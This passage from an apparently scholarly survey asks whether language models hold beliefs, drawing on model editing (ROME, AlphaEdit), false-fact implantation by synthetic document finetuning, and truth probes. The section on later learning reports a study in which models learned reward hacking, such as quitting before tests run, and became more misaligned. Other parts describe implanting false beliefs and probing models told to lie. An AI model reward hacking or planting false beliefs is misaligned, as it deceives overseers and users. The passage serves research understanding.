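Dispositionalists and interpretationists don't need to divide the model up this way, but the circuits still matter to them because circuits predict the model's mistakes. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained toy models with too little room for all the facts, about 80% of the wrong answers were true of the right subject but answered a different question. A similar error would be answering "Rome" when asked which country the Colosseum is in. A person who said this would probably have misheard the question, and we wouldn't conclude that they thought Rome was a country. If a language model often made such errors with no sign of having misread anything, a dispositionalist could call it an in-between believer. An interpretationist would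 have some reason to prefer the mechanical explanation, because it predicts the errors and no sensible set of beliefs does.

#### Redundancy and representationalism

Whether redundancy weakens representationalism depends on what the different paths produce. If they all produce much the same vector at "Merkel", that vector is the vehicle. Redundancy would then support representationalism, because the vector would play the same role however the model produced it. If the paths produce different vectors that each lead to "German", the model has several vehicles for one content. A representationalist can accept that, but after further training one path might lead to "German" and another to "French", and it would be unclear which was the model's belief.

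The hybrid paths are some evidence that the intermediate states are interchangeable, but Hochman and colleagues found such paths for only about a third of facts. The alternative paths also end much later than the main ones, which suggests that the two don't just lead to the same state. The experiments mostly test whether the model still gives the right answer, so they can't establish whether the vectors match.

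The case for calling a path a belief is weak if it works only when researchers block the usual one, because it plays no role in what the model normally does. But such a path makes a belief harder to remove, because the model may still be able to use it to reach the old answer.

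## Editing and training studies of whether one belief can be changed

A person can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else. If language models have separate beliefs of this kind, researchers should be able to add, remove or replace one at a time. The two main approaches are to calculate a small change to the weights and to train the model on text that treats the new claim as true. Either approach can often make a model repeat the claim, but it is harder to make the model reason with the claim and defend it without changing unrelated beliefs.

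### ROME and the Eiffel Tower

Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In the usual example, a model places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the researcher wants it to answer "Rome" instead.

ROME treats a weight matrix as a kind of lookup table. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, any such matrix turns input vectors ("keys") into output vectors ("values"). At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", a matrix in one MLP layer receives a key that identifies the tower and returns a value that helps later layers arrive at "Paris". ROME first records this key, *k*. It then searches for a value, *v*, that would make the model answer "Rome" if the matrix returned it. Finally, it changes the matrix *W* so that *k* produces *v*:

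*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *C* summarises how the keys for other text vary. The added term is rank-one, meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this form to identify the edited layer.

The formula also shows when an edit will affect other facts. For another key *q*, the output changes by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by

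*s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

For the Eiffel Tower, *s* is 1. If *s* is 0 for the Louvre, the edit doesn't affect the Louvre, but if *s* is 0.2, the Louvre gets a fifth of the same change. So ROME can change one subject with little effect on others only if their keys barely overlap with that subject's key. This is the same shared-weights problem as in Network A, and *s* measures how large it is.

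ROME's edits work in only one direction, as with the reversal curse. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This suggests that ROME changes an association rather than a belief.

### Where a fact is and where editing works

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, the corrupt-and-restore test that Choe and colleagues later ran on other models. For GPT-J, the averaged results pointed to layer 6. This seemed to show where the model stores facts, and that editing worked because it changed them there.

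In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the best layers to edit were often not the ones that tracing had identified. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this is because recall takes several steps. An edit can work at any step the model needs, even if the information isn't stored there.

A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found the belief. The edit may not even have removed the old belief. If several mechanisms make the answer "Paris" more likely, an edit might just make "Rome" more likely still and leave redundant recall paths to "Paris" in place.

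### Ripple effects

Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also think that it was in Italy and that a tourist in Paris couldn't walk to it. They would have no reason to change their mind about its height or about where the Louvre is. Researchers call the further changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects.

It's often unclear what else should change when one belief is edited. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, did someone move it there, or did Gustave Eiffel build it there? Was the 1889 World's Fair in Rome too? Rational people could answer these questions differently, so a test of ripple effects is fair only if it is limited to consequences that nearly anyone with the edited belief would accept.

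*What happens when you train models on false facts* used a truth probe to measure ripple effects in two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The author trained each model on documents asserting a false fact, then compared the probe's scores for that fact and for 20 statements that the fact would make more likely. For example, the discovery of a new dwarf planet makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula. Scores run from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

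| Implanted fact | Change in the fact, 3B | Change in its consequences, 3B | Change in the fact, 8B | Change in its consequences, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic gives different results in different places | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model's scores changed for the consequences in all three cases, but also for unrelated statements. The larger model's scores for unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but its scores for the consequences rose in only one case. The dwarf planet results are hard to interpret because the 8B model's score for this invented discovery was already 0.85 before training. The probe may have been measuring plausibility as much as belief.

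### Belief depth

That study used synthetic document finetuning to train the model. In this method, researchers describe a world in which the false fact is true, have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and train the target model on them. The early tests of whether this worked were easy to pass. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* points out that a model did well on them when researchers merely stated the false fact in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. The post treats this as a reason to doubt the tests. It also suggests that language models don't have crisp beliefs, only "belief-like behavioral tendencies".

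Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed more demanding tests. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, and they measure it in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in related tasks and reasoning?
- Robustness: does it keep to the fact after scrutiny and direct challenge?
- Internal representation: do its activations treat the fact as they treat true statements?

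They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Class | Number of facts | Example | What the model already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts it |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
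| After the cutoff | 5 | Assad's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | No reports of the event |

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting each fact. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts and used the most convincing one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method based on ROME that restricts its changes to directions that barely affect how the model processes a large reference sample of text. For training, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents, about 20 million tokens, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

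#### Generality

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget request tests whether the model connects hotter ovens with more wear.

Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on such tasks, but less well when a practical task depended on an egregious fact. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It could insert one aspect of a fact, but the model's other answers were inconsistent with it.

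Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. More varied documents made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. A model trained on paraphrases of one description could therefore repeat the fact without using it much elsewhere.

#### Robustness

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told each model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on documents about Kansas still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%. The prompted model now answered, correctly, that voters had defeated it. The results were similar when a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept asserting the false fact, except for some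 of the egregious ones, while prompted models often abandoned it.

Longer chains of thought, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently reduce Qwen3-32B's belief in the implanted facts. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These results are weaker evidence of conviction than they may seem, because nobody had trained the model to question its own assumptions.

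When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the model's belief in the implanted falsehoods fell substantially. But search results supporting a falsehood also persuaded the original model, so this shows mainly that models defer to what they read. People often change their minds after looking something up too, so a change of answer after a search doesn't show that the belief was shallow.

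A model might keep up a pretence under questioning, so Slocum and colleagues set up situations in which acting on a false fact would do real harm. A model told to pretend often dropped the subtle false facts and those about events before its training cutoff, whereas the model trained on documents kept them much more often. This is some of the best evidence that training on documents produces more than role-play, at least for plausible facts.

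#### Internal representation

Except for the most egregious claims, standard truth probes trained on ordinary facts usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. This happened with both prompting and synthetic documents. Prompted models abandoned their claims easily, so passing this test is weak evidence of deep belief.

Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell true from false across these and 20 other subjects. They trained each probe with one subject left out, then tested it on that subject. These "adversarial" probes detected most implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the after-cutoff facts and on three of the five before-cutoff facts.

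The before-cutoff result is more impressive than the after-cutoff one, because a model that had never read about an event had no contrary information for a probe to find. Even when a probe detects an implanted claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have responded to such differences.

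One further result suggests that models don't weigh evidence as people do. When every training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood, the model still came to believe all but the egregiously false claims about as strongly as it did without the notice. If asked, it could recognise that the documents were false. But training it on conversations in which it was explicitly told to pretend did not implant the belief. An interpretationist can still ascribe the beliefs it formed from the documents, but it's hard to interpret the model as having formed them rationally.

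### A model with two laws of gravity

Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of the actual quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when they asked it to criticise a text that made the same claim, it identified the claim as false.

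This fact was hard to implant because it conflicts with the lengths of planets' years given in the model's pretraining data. Under an inverse-cube law, the length of a planet's year would be proportional to the square of its distance from the Sun, assuming a circular orbit. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 27 Earth years. It actually lasts about 12, and the model has presumably been trained on this figure many times.

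The gravity model must still have had some information that favoured the real law. The request to criticise the text implied that something in it was false, but that alone doesn't explain the gravity model's answer. The Kansas model received the same kind of request, and its answer stayed consistent with the Kansas story and criticised only a minor detail.

A representationalist would ask which states produce the two answers. The model may store both laws and retrieve one or the other depending on the type of request. This would be fragmentation, in which information is available for some tasks but not for others, and the model would have two contradictory beliefs. Alternatively, the model may store the false law as a supposition, which it can calculate with but doesn't accept. There is a little evidence for this second possibility: when Slocum and colleagues analysed an adversarial probe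 in the smaller model, one of the features it used to identify implanted falsehoods responded to hypothetical scenarios. Deciding between the two would require finding the state that produces the physics answers and checking whether it also affects the criticism.

A dispositionalist would say that the model is an in-between believer. It solves problems as a believer in the inverse-cube law would, but criticises texts as a disbeliever would. Of the dispositions on Schwitzgebel's list, it draws consequences from the claim as a believer would, but denies the claim more often than a believer would. On this view, there is no further fact about what the model "really" believes beyond these dispositions. This seems to me the most accurate description of the present evidence, although it doesn't explain why the dispositions conflict.

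An interpretationist would look for beliefs and desires that make sense of both answers. Perhaps the model believes the real law but thinks people want the false one in a physics exercise. If so, it should use the inverse-square law when a real spacecraft's safety depends on the calculation. If it used the inverse-cube law there too, it would be better to interpret the model as having inconsistent beliefs or no settled belief about the law.

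### Implanted beliefs and later learning

Beliefs affect what people learn from new experience, but Slocum and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of models. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs*, using a belief about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task. For example, a model may make its program quit before the tests run. Models that learn to reward hack in training can start to behave worse in general, perhaps because they associate cheating with other bad conduct. Telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this broader bad behavior.

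Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by implanting the belief in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then did well on behavioural tests of belief depth, endorsing the view, applying it in related tasks and defending it when challenged.

They next trained the model on coding problems with tests that it could exploit. If it had really come to see reward hacking as harmless, learning to do it shouldn't have made it behave worse elsewhere. But it became more misaligned than models that hadn't read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A simple prompt, however, protected the model, even though prompting does worse on the usual tests of depth.

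The method did work for a new association. The model first trained on about 19,000 synthetic documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. When it then learned to hack, its ethical reasoning became more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add associations that guide later learning, but may fail to override existing ones.

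The study covered one model and one training environment, and a view about what is acceptable differs from a belief about Kansas. Still, the result exposes a gap in the definition of belief depth. A dispositionalist could reasonably count dispositions to learn as part of believing, which would make this model another in-between case. A representationalist would suspect that the old association was still in the weights and the behavioural tests had missed it.

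### Are a model's beliefs holistic?

AlphaEdit made small, targeted changes and failed, while training on thousands of varied documents often worked. This might mean that a model's beliefs are holistic, so that changing one requires changing many others. If so, Ramsey, Stich and Garon would be right that networks like these have no separate beliefs.

However, broad training doesn't require a broad change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues normally trained a rank-64 adapter, which adds a matrix of rank at most 64 to each weight matrix it modifies. Rank-1 adapters did much worse after one pass through the documents but worked well after ten. A rank-1 adapter makes the same kind of mathematical change as ROME, though presumably in many more places. The successful method needed many varied examples of the fact in use, perhaps because these teach the model when the fact is relevant.

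Slocum and colleagues also used AlphaEdit for a harder task than its designers intended. The "facts" they tried to implant were stories several paragraphs long, which they had to break up into short links between a subject and an object. The model couldn't connect a link with the rest of the story if the link left out the context, but including the context made the edit less precise. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether editing can implant a single simple fact. Ravfogel and colleagues could change one fact about a subject in their toy models and leave the subject's other facts mostly intact.

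The best evidence for holism is that training can damage unrelated beliefs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents describing hidden behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare. Although the documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, the probability that Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rather than fictional rose from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%.

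Much of this damage turned out to depend on when the training took place. Nutter and colleagues also trained the model as it was before it had learned to act as an assistant, and then added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

new weights = assistant's weights + (weights after training on the documents − weights before)

where the change in brackets comes from the earlier version of the model. With this method, which they call grafting, the figure for Harry Potter was 25% instead of 55%. In a separate test with five false facts, grafting implanted them slightly less strongly, scoring 82 instead of 93, but avoided 73% of the drift towards treating made-up things as real. If changing a belief necessarily disturbed the others, a different order of training shouldn't have helped this much.

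Defenders of beliefs in language models can also reply, with Egan, that human beliefs change in clusters. This is a good reply when the beliefs are related in content. A model that comes to believe the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also change its belief about which country the tower is in. But people don't start to believe in Harry Potter because they read about animal welfare. Such changes in a model come from shared weights or side effects of training, and the comparison with people doesn't justify them.

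In the ripple-effect study, by contrast, the 8B model's score for the cake-baking claim rose sharply while its scores for related claims barely changed. This belief, if it was one, was *more* separate than a human belief would be. Representationalists also require a belief to be available for inference, so separateness alone is not enough for them.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) came closer than anyone else has to adding and removing single beliefs. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each time placing the relevant fact in a labelled field at the start of the prompt. The trained model then tended to adopt any new fact that appeared in that field. When tested with simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, it adopted the fact 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Researchers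 can remove the fact by deleting it from the prompt. The trained model also keeps most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

The 9% figure makes the contrast look larger than it is. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source, and the original model nearly always mentioned the prompt when it went along with a fact. People can believe something and still say where they read it. But the models also differed internally. The original model's activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "incorrect" when it processed a false fact, while the trained model's activations did so about as rarely for false facts as for true ones.

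Beliefs created by a prompt gave way under challenge more often than those from training on a single fact. Prompted beliefs also last only as long as the prompt, so they don't show that the model's standing beliefs are separate.

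## Probing studies of whether a model represents truth

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that a hidden code for separate propositions would undermine their argument. The best-known candidate for such a code in language models is a truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones in activation space. If a model had such a direction and relied on it, researchers could tell whether the model accepted a statement without trusting its answer. Researchers have found many such directions, but it is harder to show that they track truth rather than something that usually accompanies it, and harder still to show that the model uses them.

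### How to train a truth probe

Researchers start with statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a similar number of false ones. They run each statement through the model and save an activation, usually the residual stream at the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole statement. They then fit a classifier to the saved activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard linear probe:

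P(true) = σ(*w*·(*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Here *h* is the activation for one statement, *μ* is the average activation over the training statements, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each dimension. A score of 2 inside the brackets of σ gives a probability of 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Training the probe changes only *w*, the truth direction. A linear probe can do very little computation, so if it succeeds, the information was already in the activations in an easily readable form.

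However, researchers supply the labels, and the probe is trained to match those labels even for statements the model is mistaken about.

### Early probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one of the first truth probes in 2023, using a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. They collected 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning about one subject.

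In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, and they again did well on most subjects. But the original statements contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
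|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated company statements | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated company statements, after extra training | 57% | 63% | 60% |

The extra training included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject. Even then, the probes did only a little better than guessing. A probe that found nothing would score about 50%, so the probes that scored well below 50% had found a property that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

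#### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that needs no labels, since people will sometimes want to know what a model knows about questions they can't answer themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a yes-no question, answers it both ways, and gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. It then looks for a direction that minimises this loss, averaged over many questions:

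loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. If the probe gives both versions 0.5, the loss is 0.25, but if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version and the average "no" activation from every "no" version, so that the probe won't just detect which word the text ends with.

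Across five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A further test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This suggests that the model still represented the right answers internally while it imitated the wrong ones.

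When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations, the probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, so researchers count whichever labelling scores better, which makes 50% the lowest possible score. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, despite the subtraction step. Detecting negation nearly minimizes the loss because exactly one statement in each pair is negated.

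### What a probe may find instead of truth

Researchers can add negated statements to the training data, but other properties are much harder to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by person X". Training requires statements that people can label with confidence, and most of these are commonly believed and easy to verify. The properties differ from truth on disputed questions, where a truth probe would be most useful but there are no reliable labels.

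CCS avoids the need for labels but not this problem. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the consistency condition just as well as a probe for truth. A probe for what a particular speaker would say can too, if the speaker accepts exactly one statement from each pair. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes a similar argument. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even when the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

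A probe may find a speaker's view, which is an especially serious problem with language models. To predict text by a conspiracy theorist, a model needs information about what conspiracy theorists say. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes, many of which failed when models played characters with false beliefs.

Even a probe that reliably finds the truth may not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. This person makes excellent forecasts by reversing the tips. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's information, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys the wrong stocks. A probe could similarly extract correct answers from activations that the model uses differently.

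#### Whether a model has any use for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a model has no use for truth because it only predicts words. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about making a profit but needs accurate beliefs about companies to do so. They also point out that accurate beliefs don't help in some environments, so researchers have to check whether a given model has them.

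Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found one way that learning to predict text can lead a model to track truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so detecting that one statement was false helped predict the next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones along a direction in its internal representations. This counters the claim that a model trained to predict text has no use for truth, though in this setting the direction is useful because it indicates what kind of text the model is processing. A model could use it for that purpose without relying on it when making plans or giving advice.

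### Truth directions in larger models

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) addressed several of these problems. It used simple, unambiguous statements on varied subjects, including negations, and tested models from the LLaMA-2 family. To decide which activations to study, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. One group of activations that affected the verdict was over the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model stores its assessment of the statement there.

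They obtained their preferred direction by subtraction:

*w* = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements)

This method was about as good as ordinary training at classifying statements, and the directions it found had more influence on the model's outputs. Adjusting activations along these directions made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

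Marks and Tegmark also checked that the directions didn't just separate likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the statement false. Across the negated city statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63.

In at least some cases, the probes had learned more than the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published results with those of classifiers given only the words. After training on number comparisons and testing on Spanish vocabulary, the word-only classifiers were right 49% of the time, and the probes were right 97% of the time in both the 13B and 70B models. But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test data only "smaller than" statements, the 13B probe was right 7% of the time and the 70B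 probe 55%.

#### A direction that combines two cues

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe may combine truth with "close association", such as the link between "Beijing" and "China". This could produce the failures on negated statements if, for example, the activations contained one number for how closely the Colosseum and the country are associated and another for whether the statement is true, and the probe combined them.

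| Statement | Association | Truth | Probe that adds both | Probe that uses only truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in Italy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The Colosseum is in Spain | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| The Colosseum is not in Italy | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| The Colosseum is not in Spain | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If a positive score means "true", both probes classify the first two statements correctly, but the probe that adds both cues misclassifies the other two. Someone who trained only on affirmative statements would have no reason to prefer the more accurate probe, and might well get the one that adds both cues, because it separates those statements by a wider margin.

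### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model. They intend these criteria for language models, not as a definition of belief in general, because a model's internal states are much easier to inspect than a person's, but its behaviour is harder to interpret.

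Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell's probes meet this criterion on their own data, but the probes' failure on negations shows why accuracy isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on bad evidence could have reasonable but false beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed at their tasks.

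A coherent representation of truth must classify logically related statements compatibly and rewordings of a statement the same way. It must also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Burns and colleagues designed CCS to train probes to be coherent across each statement and its negation, but the probes on LLaMA 30b achieved this by detecting negation.

Later results on coherence are better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues found that it also depends on the layer. They trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. The probes misclassified almost all the negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but classified them correctly in the middle layers. So negation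 is not a general obstacle to finding a truth direction, although a probe in an early layer can classify affirmative statements very accurately without having found one.

#### Uniformity

A uniform representation works the same way across subjects. If a model marked truths about cities and truths about numbers in unrelated ways, Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that it had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single representation of truth. They admit that this criterion is partly about what is useful to researchers.

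Poulis and colleagues tested uniformity with harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the model contained the information, but in a different direction. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also changed the direction almost completely in the early and middle layers.

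Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. These probes almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match what the user says they believe. But a probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, including sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction existed even though the narrower probes had missed it.

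The joint probe's success is weaker evidence of a single representation than it seems. If truths about cities lay along one direction and truths about arithmetic along a perpendicular one, the sum of the two directions would separate true statements from false ones on both topics. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so there is plenty of room for such combinations. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specialised ones.

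#### Use

The model must also use the representation as a belief. The best-known evidence that models do this comes from Marks and Tegmark, who changed a model's verdict by altering its activations. But the verdict was the word "true" or "false", so the intervention could have worked by making one of those words more likely, without changing anything the model would rely on for another task. Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined test, in which the altered model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, would be much more convincing.

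Some recent experiments suggest that the features a truth probe detects can differ considerably from those the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, which describes an activation as a sum of many simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

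They then removed features after telling the model to answer deceptively. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The shared features clearly affect the output. But in a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of positive evidence for "True", but the result would be much the same if the features simply made the model more likely to answer "True".

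Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama 8B uses truth directions by adding them to its activations while it answered factual questions. On average, specialised directions improved the log odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05, while the general direction reduced them by 0.07. These effects are tiny, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds by only about 1.05. But they suggest that the best direction for reading truth across subjects isn't the one that guides the model's answers. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) similarly finds that probes can predict early in a chain of thought whether the final answer will be correct, but that the probe's direction may not be the best for steering the reasoning.

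In the most extreme example, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly in a setting where the model never answered truthfully. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations had no consistent effect on the model's answers. The additions were at most 8.6% of the activation's typical size, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from larger ones.

### Hidden knowledge

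If a model contains information that it doesn't use in its answers, it might know more than it tells people. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define this precisely. For a given question, they pair each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one and use some method to score the answers. The model's knowledge according to that method is

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

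The paper's full definition averages *K* over every wording of the question. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal activations gives a clearly higher average *K* across many facts than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

In one of their examples, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma's probabilities for writing each answer ranked three of the pairs correctly. Its probabilities for saying "True" when asked whether each answer was correct ranked five correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

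They tested Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling about 1,000 answers per question. The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best external method's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

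These results show that the activations contain useful information that ordinary sampling misses, but it is less clear that the model has knowledge it fails to express. The probe had learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the external methods had no such training. The probe might have learned, for example, to correct for these models' tendency to overrate famous names. A fairer comparison would also train a classifier on the output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question and did not test whether the models knew related facts.

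The difference between the two external methods is at least as interesting to a dispositionalist. The models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, as people often are when a name is on the tip of their tongue, and a dispositionalist would call such a model an in-between believer. A representationalist would want to know whether the information the probe reads affects what the model does. If it doesn't, that information fails the use criterion, however accurate the probe is.

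### Truth directions and additive recall

Additive recall suggests a different explanation of hidden knowledge. The residual stream is a sum, so a linear probe's score is also a sum. Leaving aside a constant and the rescaling step,

*w*·*h* = *w*·*e* + *w*·*c*₁ + *w*·*c*₂ + … + *w*·*c*ₖ

where *e* is the starting vector and each *c* is what one attention head or MLP layer has added at that position so far. This is the formula for a logit with the probe's direction *w* in place of the fixed vector for a token. The model's output layer weighs the contributions in one way and the probe weighs them in another, which researchers chose with the help of the right answers.

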